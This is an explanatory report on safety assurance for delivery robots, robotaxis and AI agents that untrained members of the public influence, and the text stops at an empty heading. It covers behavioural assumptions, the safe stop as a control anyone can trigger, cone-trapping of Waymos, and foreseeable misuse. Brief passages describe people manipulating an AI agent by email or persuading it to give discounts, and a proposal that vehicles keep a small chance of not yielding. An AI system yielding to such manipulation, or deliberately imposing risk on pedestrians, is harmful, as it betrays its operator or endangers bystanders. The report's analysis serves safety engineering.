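# Assuring AI systems whose behaviour is partly shaped by untrained members of the public

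## What assurance is, and who counts as the public

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, or otherwise fit for a stated use. Engineers do this by setting out their claims about the system, the arguments and evidence for those claims, and the assumptions behind them. This is easiest when the people around the system are trained and someone controls who can get near it. Delivery robots, driverless cars and AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as placing orders, as well as answering questions) operate among people who have no training and no obligations towards the system. What those people do affects what the system does next.

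### A delivery robot and its argument

A hazard is a state of a system that, together with some condition around it, can lead to harm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of teaching slides on one method of hazard analysis, pairs the state with the worst surroundings it could meet. By this definition, a robot delivering groceries along a pavement is a hazard when it rolls fast towards a blind corner, even if nobody is coming round it. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

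A robot can create a hazard without colliding with anyone, or even moving. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) recounts incidents in which delivery robots blocked a kerb cut, the dropped stretch of kerb that lets wheels up from the road, and so kept a wheelchair user in the street, where someone else's car could hit them.

An assurance case is a written argument that the system is safe enough. It consists of claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions they rest on. A very small one, with made-up test results, might claim that the robot stops before a pedestrian walking towards it can touch it. The evidence would be track tests in which the robot, travelling at 1.5 metres per second, always stopped within one second of a person coming within 3.1 metres of it. The assumption would be that pedestrians approach no faster than 1.6 metres per second.

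In that one second the robot rolls forward at most 1.5 metres and the pedestrian covers 1.6, a total of 3.1 metres, so the claim holds. But if a child runs at the robot at 4 metres per second, the child covers the whole 3.1 metres in under 0.8 seconds and arrives while the wheels are still turning. The behavioural assumption has failed, even though the brakes worked and the tests were conducted honestly. A behavioural assumption is a stated limit on what people will do, on which a safety claim depends.

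The walking speed is real, unlike the test results. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the machine-safety equipment maker Pilz, gives it as 1,600 millimetres per second. Engineers use the standard to decide how far safeguards must stand from a dangerous machine. The international standards body ISO limits the 2024 edition to protecting people aged 14 and over, and excludes anyone who approaches by running, jumping or falling. That limit is reasonable for a workshop, but outside a primary school at the end of the day it would exclude most of the people there.

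A claim also holds only under stated operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, layouts and people the system should expect. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) treats the description of those conditions as the scope within which engineers have to show that the system is safe. If the description is not detailed enough, the machine will meet situations that nobody considered and that the assurance does not cover. The same can happen with a good description if the machine is used outside the conditions described, for example if a robot tested on wide, dry pavements is used on a street with a Saturday market. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore calls for two descriptions, one of the conditions the designers intended and one of the conditions where the vehicle actually runs.

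Even a careful developer probably can't list everything a system might encounter. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that a complete description may be intractable for a system in a complex, open world. On streets, things that aren't on the list keep turning up. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a delivery robot that, in September 2022, hesitated at a line of police tape and then drove into a crime scene while onlookers filmed it.

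### The factory fence and the shopping centre

Engineers made assumptions about human behaviour long before robots were used on pavements. Many of those assumptions were about factories, where managers can make people behave as assumed, which robot operators can't do with the public on a pavement.

The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, explains how to protect people from industrial robots in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its technical manual. Fences keep people away from the moving arm, and sensors detect anyone who gets close. Those who program, run or repair the robot should complete safety training before they start the job and be able to show that they can do it safely. After that, written procedures, supervision and permits to work govern what they do. OSHA counts unauthorised access as a separate source of hazard, because a person who wanders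 in may not know the dangers or which safeguards are switched on.

Each of these measures supports an assumption about people in the safety argument. The fence ensures that nobody stands within reach while the arm runs by itself. Training supports the assumption that anyone who goes inside to program the arm knows how it may move. Supervision is there in case somebody forgets.

Fencing and training do not always prevent accidents. In one accident in OSHA's chapter, a worker entered the restricted space during automatic operation and the robot pinned them against a post. Poor fencing was a possible cause. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) searched OSHA's accident records from 1984 onwards for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Training also has a side effect. The most common problem among the human errors OSHA describes is over-familiarity,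 where people who know the machine well put themselves in its way.

Most factory safeguards do not transfer easily to a security robot in a shopping centre. The centre cannot fence off the robot, because its job is to move among shoppers. Nor can it train the shoppers, who arrive without notice, stay an hour and may never return. A guard might watch the robot but has little say over how strangers walk. The centre cannot discipline shoppers the way an employer can discipline a worker who climbs the fence, though it can ask them to leave, usually after the event. Warning signs, flashing lights and horns do transfer easily, but OSHA treats them as additions to other safeguards.

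Winfield and colleagues contrast industrial robot operators, who must take courses and follow strict safety protocols, with the people who use robots in homes, hospitals and malls. These users include children and frail people, and they get about as much preparation as they would for a vacuum cleaner. Their surroundings are also harder for robots because they are untidy, changeable and arranged for humans.

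A less obvious loss is the trained operator. In older automated systems, as Osborne and colleagues explain, a human made or oversaw the decisions, so engineers could keep those decisions safe through procedures, training and supervision. That human also dealt with the unexpected. An autonomous machine in a shopping centre therefore has neither a trained operator nor trained people around it. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots whose AI models turn camera images and verbal instructions into movement, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) find that service robots meet a broader range of untrained users than household robots do, in surroundings that are harder to control than a factory's.

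Winfield and colleagues expect this to make accidents more likely. Their reasoning is sound, but their prediction is based on conditions rather than a count of accidents. They knew of one accident in which a mall security robot bruised a child's leg, and only because a national newspaper had reported it. With records this poor, a short list of known injuries is not evidence of safety either.

### Operator, customer, bystander

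The operator is the organisation that runs the system in service, or its trained staff. A member of the public is anyone else who affects the system or is affected by it, and who has neither the training nor a duty to operate it. Members of the public are either customers, such as shoppers, passengers and chatbot users, who choose to use the system, or bystanders, who encounter it without choosing to.

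Texas traffic law makes the first of these distinctions in much the same way. Under the Transportation Code chapter *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019), only a business may operate a pavement delivery robot, and a person does not become the operator by requesting a delivery. A human agent of the business must be able to monitor the robot or take control of it.

The workshop paper *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020) argued that research on human-robot interaction (HRI) had studied users and overlooked bystanders, whom it called "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, count among InCoPs pedestrians who have to steer round a robot, people who work on the same street, and onlookers who watch from a distance. They add that some robots, such as cleaning and delivery machines, may meet mostly InCoPs. A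 safety argument built around the user would then leave out most of the people those robots meet.

Suppose a father orders groceries for delivery by robot, and his four-year-old runs out to greet it. Under these definitions, the father is a customer, and the child, who has not meaningfully chosen to be involved, is a bystander. The developer's safety argument should not treat the father as a supervisor, because he is responsible for the child, not for running the robot, and nobody has told him how close the child can safely get to it.

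Suppose a woman books a driverless taxi and brings a friend. The friend is also a customer because she chooses to use the taxi, even though she has no account, pays nothing and never saw the instructions in the app. Safety advice shown only on the booking screen would reach just one of the two passengers. Another friend, who stands on the kerb holding the door open to finish a conversation, is a bystander, even while touching the vehicle.

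A shop worker may count as part of the operator or as a member of the public. If her employer runs the cleaning robot and has trained her to restart it, she is part of the operator. A worker from the shop next door is a bystander. An assistant is harder to classify if her manager has told her to push the robot when it gets stuck but has not trained her. It is better to count her as part of the operator, because her lack of training is then a fault that the operator can correct, whereas it would be overlooked if she were counted as a member of the public.

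People who contact a system by email are harder to classify. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its inbox and place orders, and a stranger writes in to offer cheap printer paper. She is a bystander if she expects a person to read the message, because she hasn't chosen to deal with the agent. If she knows about the agent and words her offer to suit it, she is using the system, and in this sense she is a customer even though she is selling. The company cannot tell from the message which she is. A safety argument that depends on this distinction, for instance by assuming that everyone who writes to the agent has accepted some terms of use, is therefore hard to defend.

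*Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) includes still more people. It groups the people around a public robot under service, street life and public discourse, and the last group includes people for whom the robot is a matter of public concern. A resident who campaigns against delivery robots might get them banned, but he has no influence on what a robot does at a crossing. In an assurance case, he becomes a bystander when a robot appears on his street.

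### Three ways to be inside the boundary

The assurance boundary is the line between what an assurance case covers and what it leaves out. The public can be inside it in three senses, so people who just say that the public is inside or outside tend to misunderstand each other. A person is protected if harm to that person counts in the argument, modelled if the argument includes an analysis of how that person behaves, and relied on if the system is safe only when that person acts in a certain way.

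A person can be protected without being modelled. Osborne and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle deciding whether to enter a roundabout. A cyclist coming round from the right is both protected and modelled, because the analysis has to include her. They treat a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind the shuttle as irrelevant because he will not affect the decision, so he is not modelled at that moment. He is still protected, because an injury to him would still count.

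Osborne and colleagues point out that stopping can be dangerous too, because if the shuttle brakes suddenly when no cyclist is there, the vehicle behind may run into it. To avoid this, the driver behind has to keep a distance and react in time. An engineer who writes down "when in doubt, stop" as the safe option has begun to rely on that driver, perhaps without noticing. The people to worry about most are those the argument relies on but does not model, because nobody has asked whether they will do what is needed.

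The law can settle one of the three and leave the others open. Under the Texas Transportation Code, a delivery robot must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably obstruct them, and the business behind it must carry at least $100,000 of liability cover, so pedestrians are plainly protected. But the same rules allow 10 miles per hour on a pavement, about three times the speed of the robot in the small example above, and require only brakes that can bring the delivery robot to "a controlled stop", without specifying a distance. The developer has to work out how pedestrians move and how much room they need.

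A delivery robot's reliance on passers-by is easy to miss because people accommodate it so readily. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) uses video recordings to describe the work people in the street do to accommodate these robots, which are in effect "granted passage". Whether this amounts to reliance in the safety sense depends on what happens when people stop doing that work. A robot stuck on a wide pavement delivers the groceries late, whereas one stuck halfway across a road may depend on a stranger for its safety.

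The assumption about walking speed also involves a little reliance on pedestrians. It is worded only as a description of them, but they can also run, and a claim that fails when they run depends on their choosing to walk.

The same person can also have different roles in different hazards. In the earlier example, a robot blocks the ramp and leaves a wheelchair user in the road. She is protected, in that her injury would count. The developer may have modelled her with some care as a moving object for the robot to avoid, but never as someone who needs the ramp. Until the robot moves, her safety depends on her own skill at avoiding cars.

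## How a person becomes an input to the machine

A shopper who steps in front of a cleaning robot and makes it stop is an input to the robot, even though she doesn't touch it or know how it works. An input is anything outside a machine that affects what the machine does. A person's behaviour is an input if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would ever make the machine act differently. In the roundabout example from the previous section, the cyclist's behaviour is an input, but the behaviour of the pedestrian behind the shuttle usually isn't.

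### From disturbance to coupling

Engineers often describe a system by how it gets from one moment to the next:

next state = f(state, machine's action, person's action)

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of a delivery robot and the people near it. Over the next half second, the robot brakes or keeps moving, a pedestrian steps forward or stands still, and the function f gives the resulting positions and speeds. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses about the simplest possible version. A car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, each moves one or two squares per turn, and the next state is their new positions.

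The formula does not specify where the person's action comes from. The easiest assumption is that the machine has no effect on it, so people step off the kerb at the same rate whatever the robot did a moment ago or last month. Engineers call an influence treated this way a disturbance. Wind is an example, because it blows just as hard however the robot steers.

People look at a machine before they move, so a more accurate description needs a second line:

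person's action = g(what the machine has done so far, everything else)

The person and the machine influence each other, which is called coupling. A pedestrian may respond to whether an approaching car slowed down in the last two seconds, and also to a neighbour's account of stepping in front of a similar car last year.

People and machines can influence each other within a few seconds, and this is easy to show. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) draws on an experiment that timed when people began to cross in front of a stopping car. The car always stopped 4 metres away, but people set off earlier when it had approached slowly and from a shorter distance. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) predicts how human drivers brake and accelerate when they meet an autonomous vehicle (AV) at an intersection. When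 the AV yielded, the human driver accelerated early, then waited and braked before going. When it did not yield, the human driver gave way.

### Which safety arguments survive coupling

The safety argument for the delivery robot in the previous section still holds when pedestrians react to the robot. It covers every pedestrian who approaches at up to 1.6 metres per second, including those who aren't paying attention and those who have studied how the robot brakes. Any argument that covers every action within a limit also covers people's reactions to the machine, provided they stay within that limit.

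A limit based on how fast people usually move may still not hold, because the robot can change how they behave. People usually walk at 1.6 metres per second or less, but children may run if they find the robot funny. A limit set by the human body is more robust, because nothing the robot does can make anyone faster than a sprinter. However, it would leave the robot hardly able to move on a busy pavement. If the developer allows for someone sprinting at 8 metres per second, the robot has to start braking when anyone comes within 9.5 metres, because the sprinter could cover 8 metres in the second it takes to stop, and the robot would travel another 1.5.

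Arguments based on how often people do something are less reliable. In an example with invented numbers, each car in a fleet of 500 robotaxis has 1,000 encounters with pedestrians a day, and in 2 of them somebody steps out and forces it to brake hard. One hard stop in 10,000 ends with the vehicle behind hitting the robotaxi. The fleet makes 1,000 hard stops a day, so it should expect one such collision every ten days. If people discover that the cars always stop, and step out in 20 encounters per 1,000 instead of 2, the fleet should expect a collision every day, even though the brakes and the drivers behind haven't changed. The developer measured the original rate correctly, but it depended on what people believed about the cars at the time.

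Tests on recorded traffic have a similar weakness. A developer can run new driving software against recordings of real pedestrians and check that it avoids all of them. But the people in the recordings were responding to the old software. If the new version slows down earlier, a real pedestrian might take that as a sign to cross, but the recorded one will keep waiting. The test is therefore informative only until the new software drives differently from the old.

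Coupling also breaks guarantees that the machine will reach its destination. If people block a robot's path at random, its delays average out over the week. But someone who wants to stop the robot can block it for as long as they like, and the claim that it avoids collisions will still be true.

Some coupling may improve safety. If drivers give way to an AV that doesn't yield, there may be fewer collisions than a model of inattentive drivers would predict. The developer is then relying on those drivers and should say so in the argument.

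### Four routes from the public to the machine

People affect these systems through where they stand, what they press or trigger, what they say or write, and what the developer learns from them.

People probably become inputs most often through their physical position, without meaning to. On 20 September 2026 a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove through a farmers' market in Denver while vendors were setting up. Nobody was hurt. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two versions. The organisers said that the car drove around the barricades. A local broadcaster reported that someone had moved them aside for vendors, and that the car followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. If the broadcaster was right, the vendor helped lead the car into the market with no reason to suspect they were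 doing so.

People also use door handles, touchscreens and stop buttons, and some children trigger a robot's bumper. Speech and writing matter most for AI agents. For example, a customer may be able to persuade one to give a discount.

Standing, pressing and speaking all enter the formula as the person's action, but when a developer copies what people do, or retrains a system on what its users say, the rule that determines the machine's own action changes. The change then affects people who meet the machine later, perhaps in another city. For example, human drivers go round a stopped delivery truck even if they have to cross a double yellow line, and The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo's cars now do so too.

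### The safe stop as a control open to everyone

Under a safe-stop rule, a machine halts when a person is too close or something has gone wrong. The rule works well for preventing collisions and keeps the safety argument short, but it also lets anyone who can get in front of a car make it stop.

A pedestrian can stop a self-driving car by stepping in front of it, much as a factory worker can stop a machine by pressing its emergency button. The factory worker has training and a supervisor, while the pedestrian needs nobody's permission and may have no training. Pedestrians can't choose where the car goes, but they can control when and where it stops and, by staying in its way, for how long.

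A person can become an input to the machine without using their body. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that a man in Denver trapped and egged Waymo cars about 30 times in autumn 2026. The attacks began in September, the month Waymo launched its service there. The man would stop his car in front of a Waymo, put orange cones around it and throw eggs at it, sometimes from his own seat. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the cones worked because Waymo's software treats them as marking areas the car must not enter.

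The figure of 30 comes from Waymo. A company investigator reported seven of the attacks to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Even if the man carried out only those seven, they show how little the method requires. He exploited two rules that no sensible developer would drop, one against driving into other vehicles and one against driving through cones, which protects road workers.

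A developer who assumes that such behaviour is illegal and will therefore stay rare needs to check what local prosecutors actually do. Denver prosecutors told the *Denver Post* that there was no damage and so they did not believe a crime had occurred, though they kept collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo disagreed about the damage, since it had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning.

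The consequences are worse when someone is inside the car. Late one night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. According to Watson's own account, summarised in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), the car stayed where it was for about ten minutes while the attackers shattered the windscreen. He could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger. Waymo has refused to release the video to him.

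If the attackers were in front of the car, staying still protected them but left Watson exposed to attack. Driving off would have protected Watson but endangered the attackers. In the previous section's terms, all three were protected, but no action by the car was safe for everyone. Calling a halted car safe assumes that whoever halted it means no harm to the people inside.

The conflict is this stark only when people block every way out. If the attackers had all been on one side, the car could have left without touching anyone, provided its software could tell a person in its path from a person nearby. A stop rule based on distance alone would have kept the car there even with a clear path.

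Stopping can also hurt people when nobody is attacking. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that hard braking injured test drivers at both companies. Where a car stops matters too. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, China, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A stopped car can also endanger people who are neither in it nor in front of it. In Austin, city leaders said that Waymos had obstructed emergency crews responding to a mass shooting, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

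The safe stop is still a reasonable rule, because in nearly all encounters the person in front just wants to cross the road. But the safety argument must also cover what happens after the car has stopped, and somebody has to be able to end the stop. A button that lets the passenger edge the car forward would have helped Watson, but an impatient passenger could also use it to push through a crowd at a crossing and injure bystanders. Remote staff are a better choice, because the operator can train them. The argument must then cover what they can do remotely and how fast they answer, since ten minutes is too slow when someone is breaking the windscreen.

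### The game of chicken

The man in Denver went out of his way to stop the cars. Far more people would have a reason to stop them if it saved a few seconds on the way to work, and game theorists have predicted that people will do this. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants to win but would rather swerve than crash.

Adam Millard-Ball applied the game of chicken to people on foot in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). His own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), starts from the observation that pedestrians today usually wait even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver and will obey the law. As long as it can see far enough and has room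 to brake, pedestrians can cross in front of it "with impunity".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the prediction works and what it depends on. Suppose a pedestrian has to wait 10 seconds for a car to pass, and would give up a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) to avoid being hit. If she crosses instead of waiting, she loses, on average, a million seconds multiplied by the chance that the car fails to stop.

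| What the pedestrian sees | Chance that it fails to stop | Average cost of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human driver | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 seconds | Wait |
| A robotaxi she recognises | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 seconds | Cross |
| A car that could be either, where 90% are robotaxis | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100 seconds | Wait |

She steps out only if she believes that the chance is below 1 in 100,000. On these numbers, if she can't tell robotaxis from other cars, about 99% of the cars must be robotaxis before she will cross. The Drive reported that Millard-Ball's paper includes the same qualification, that people have to be able to identify the autonomous cars. Waymo's conspicuous sensors make its cars fairly easy to identify.

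Millard-Ball expected this to slow traffic in dense city centres and shift some trips to walking and cycling. Cities might respond by fencing pedestrians off from the road, or by giving them more road space. He also thought self-driving cars might cut in front of each other, since the other car could be relied on to brake.

The predictions depend on the preferences assumed in the game, so different payoffs give different predictions. In one game in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the modified payoffs make yielding the better choice for cyclists whether the AV goes or stops, so the cyclists yield and the AVs go.

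Soni and Fox study Sequential Chicken, a version of the game of chicken in which a car and a pedestrian choose repeatedly between slow and fast as they approach each other. Going slowly loses time. If neither gives way, both receive a crash penalty, also measured in seconds. The researchers solve the game by working backwards from the crossing point. At each pair of positions, the players face a two-by-two game whose four outcomes are the possible next pairs of positions. In the solution, each player becomes more likely to yield as the distance shrinks, but neither is ever certain to.

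A robot that always yields may end up going nowhere, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. To avoid this, Soni and Fox propose that a car keep a very small chance of not yielding, so that pedestrians have some reason to let it pass. The threat could be a small risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. This may get traffic moving, but a developer who adopts it can no longer claim that the car always gives way to people. In the safety argument, the developer would have to justify deliberately exposing pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to.

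In a test of the model, 27 volunteers each crossed in front of a real vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps to match its speed. A passenger held down a handle that cut the power when released. The volunteers won 57% of the contests, but that figure doesn't show who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

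The volunteers' behaviour fitted a crash penalty of only 3 seconds, when a real collision ought to count as millions of seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the low speeds, the passenger with the handle and the discomfort of a near miss may all have contributed. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said that they had been testing him on purpose, and that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

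The model also uses only current positions and has no memory of earlier encounters, so a pedestrian in it cannot learn over a month that this company's cars always stop. Such learning is the kind of coupling that matters most for Millard-Ball's prediction.

### What people do on real streets

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most detailed recent field evidence. It used traffic recordings made by Waymo's cars to measure the gap when another driver cut in. The median gap was 7.58 metres across 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres across 3,172 in front of a human driver. A difference of about two metres remained between cars travelling at similar speeds.

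This pattern suggests that drivers take advantage of the Waymo's caution, and some may, but the closest cut-ins, those under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). The researchers could calculate a time to collision in only 61 of the 706 Waymo cases, because the gap was not closing in the others. They also acknowledge that the Waymo leaves more room ahead, which may change which gaps drivers accept. The recordings come from a dataset first described in 2021, when far fewer people had dealt with a robotaxi.

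Even if drivers do behave differently around AVs, they may be responding more to their beliefs about AVs than to how a particular one drives. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews experiments in which drivers followed AVs more closely than they followed human drivers, and cites researchers who attribute such reactions to trust in the technology. If they are right, one company's reputation could make drivers bolder around another company's cars.

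Surveys conflict on whether pedestrians are more cautious around automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a 2022 Australian questionnaire in which 493 people were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, a survey from 2025, pedestrians were more cautious towards automated vehicles in every scenario but one. Both results are weak evidence because the surveys asked people what they would do, and many respondents may never have encountered an automated vehicle.

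A more basic difficulty is that robotaxis don't always yield. Ionescu reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (December 2024) that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler had recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. According to Slashdot, Waymo replied that its car might decide not to stop if the cars alongside weren't yielding. Phil Koopman, who studies AV safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the cars should stop conspicuously, partly because other drivers might then follow their example. His argument also depends on coupling, but here the coupling would make the street safer.

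Waymo seems to be moving in the other direction. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes a Waymo that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and says that the company wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable. In the calculation above, a pedestrian who has seen a car do that would raise his estimate of the chance that it fails to stop, and a small increase is enough to make him wait again.

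Sometimes neither side takes priority. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier video research on stand-offs in which a self-driving car appears to wait for another car, then starts to move just as the other one does, and both stop again. Unlike Millard-Ball's pedestrian, these drivers plainly did not know what the self-driving car would do.

San Francisco had something like his gridlock on 4 July 2026. According to Barmann, the mayor wrote that Waymos had struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians until they were stuck in traffic lanes and blocking key streets. But people leaving a fireworks show can block a cautious car just by walking home. So although the jam is good evidence that crowds can stop robotaxis, it only weakly supports the claim that people have learned to exploit them.

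*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece from Changing Lanes, argues that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are already learning that robotaxis give way, though it offers anecdotes and no counts. It favours social pressure as the remedy, backed by alarms and by remote staff telling people over a loudspeaker to step away. That might embarrass someone who crosses against the lights, but it would be unlikely to deter a man who drives around Denver with a boot full of traffic cones.

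The evidence so far supports a more modest claim than Millard-Ball's. People adjust to these machines and some exploit the stop rule, but whether pedestrians in general will take priority is still open. A direct test would be to count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and in front of human drivers at the same crossing. Researchers would have to record the software version, because pedestrians who are used to a car that yields readily may take some time to notice that it now yields less.

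## What a developer must foresee

Waymo never intended anyone to trap its cars with traffic cones. Whether its safety argument should have covered the man in Denver depends on whether the company should have expected someone like him. Safety standards address this by sorting the ways people use a product into categories, and developers are responsible for only some of those categories.

### Intended use, error, misuse and abnormal use

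ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) is the general standard for designing safe machines, and narrower machine standards build on it. It defines intended use as use "in accordance with the information for use provided in the instructions", and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Designers who follow the standard start by setting the limits of the machine, which include both kinds of use, before they list any hazards.

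Medical devices need finer distinctions, because patients with little skill or training now operate some of them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (2015, amended 2020), defines normal use as operating a device according to its instructions, or according to accepted practice if there are none. Normal use includes mistakes. A use error is a mistake that makes the device respond differently from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Departing from the instructions without causing such a response is not a use error.

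In abnormal use, the user deliberately goes against normal use in a way that the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of controlling through the user interface. IEC's examples include sabotage and reckless use.

A shop robot that carries a customer's bags could meet all four.

| Term | What the customer does |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Puts her bags in the tray and lets the robot follow her |
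| Use error | Presses "return" to get her bags back, and the robot drives off to its charging point |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Sits her toddler in the tray |
| Abnormal use | Tapes over the sensors so that the robot will push through a crowd |

Abnormal use can be foreseeable, because ISO's test for foreseeability is whether the designer could predict the behaviour, while IEC's test for abnormal use is whether the user acted deliberately and whether a better interface could have prevented it. A developer could easily predict the tape if the robot is slow in crowds and its customers are in a hurry. IEC's design process does not assess or reduce the risks of abnormal use, but under a note to the definition, the manufacturer must still consider means of control outside the interface. This robot, for example, could be designed not to move when a sensor detects nothing.

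The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, says only the standards committees know why the definition mentions what the manufacturer can control. Its example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator. Under this condition, the manufacturer can't call the technician's behaviour abnormal until it has dealt with the reason for it. If the alarms go off so often that staff stop listening, the manufacturer could reasonably change the interface to time them better, so it must still deal with the technician's behaviour.

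In their guidance for people who write standards, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC limit reasonably foreseeable misuse to lawful behaviour in good faith. Anything else is abuse, which manufacturers can generally ignore outside fields such as security. This rule works badly on a street. Where crossing against the lights is an offence, a pedestrian who knowingly does so in front of a robotaxi would be abusing it, and the developer could ignore behaviour that is common at busy junctions. The man in Denver is also hard to classify, because prosecutors did not believe he had committed a crime, but he was hardly acting in good faith.

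All these definitions are about use, and a bystander does not use the machine. A pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery robot has no instructions to follow or disobey, so under a literal reading she can neither misuse the robot nor make a use error. A developer who lists only misuses will miss most of what happens on a pavement. It is better to apply ISO's test, whether the behaviour is readily predictable, to everyone near the machine. ISO's definition of a task gives this some support, since it covers what people do on the machine or in its vicinity.

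Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from an AI system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The developer sets the intended purpose through its sales material as well as its instructions. If an advertisement shows children hugging a robot, the developer can hardly call hugging a misuse.

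The reference to other AI systems matters for AI agents. In the earlier example of a company whose agent reads its inbox, the stranger offering cheap printer paper might have her own agent write the email. The company's developer would then have to foresee what her agent might write, as well as what she might write herself.

ISO is revising ISO 12100, but the part about misuse looks settled. The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), kept the definition of misuse word for word and added a reference to AI whose behaviour evolves by itself. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage* reports that this draft failed its vote and describes a dispute over the term "tolerable risk". A third draft, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), came out in July.

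### Three ways out for the developer

British law requires manufacturers and employers to make risks as low as is reasonably practicable. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) sets out what this means for a robot developer. The developer is responsible for a harm unless it was not foreseeable, the precaution against it was not reasonably practicable, or it lay outside the scope of the developer's undertaking. The developer has to show this objectively, so being small or inexperienced is no excuse. This is an engineers' summary, and a court would go into more detail, but it is a good guide to what a safety argument has to cover.

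If a stranger picks up a delivery robot and puts it on a railway line, the developer may have been unable to foresee the railway line but able to foresee that someone would pick up the robot. Engineers can't list every hazard, so, as Dogramadzi and colleagues explain, they classify hazards by type and then use their knowledge and intuition to think of instances. People predictably pick up small machines and leave them elsewhere. If the robot alerts its operator whenever its wheels leave the ground, the operator will be alerted in this case too, even though nobody thought of railway lines.

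British courts accept that a precaution is not reasonably practicable if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In an example with invented numbers, children knock over a shopping-centre robot once a year, one fall in 50 injures a child, and the developer values preventing such an injury at £20,000. The expected harm is £400 a year. If a wider base would prevent most of the falls for £150 a year, the developer should fit one. An attendant for the robot would cost £30,000 a year, 75 times the expected harm, so the developer need not hire one.

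Suppose toppling the robot becomes a popular game among children, who knock it down 50 times a year even with the wider base. The expected harm rises to £20,000 a year, and £30,000 for an attendant no longer looks grossly disproportionate. The attendant was unnecessary only as long as children left the robot alone. An injury counts the same in the calculation whoever caused the fall.

The developer's undertaking is the hardest to define. Under the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act, employers must conduct their undertaking so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their employment to risk. This duty protects strangers, but it does not make the developer responsible for everything they do near a robot. If a robot draws a crowd and a pickpocket steals from people in it, the thefts are outside the undertaking. If the crowd spills off the pavement into traffic,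 the developer is in a weaker position, because it could have programmed the robot to stop somewhere with more room.

Dogramadzi and colleagues consider foreseeability and scope the hardest of these tests for mobile robots. Much of what such a robot encounters has nothing to do with its task, so they developed a method for surveying its surroundings.

### A robot standard for homes and offices

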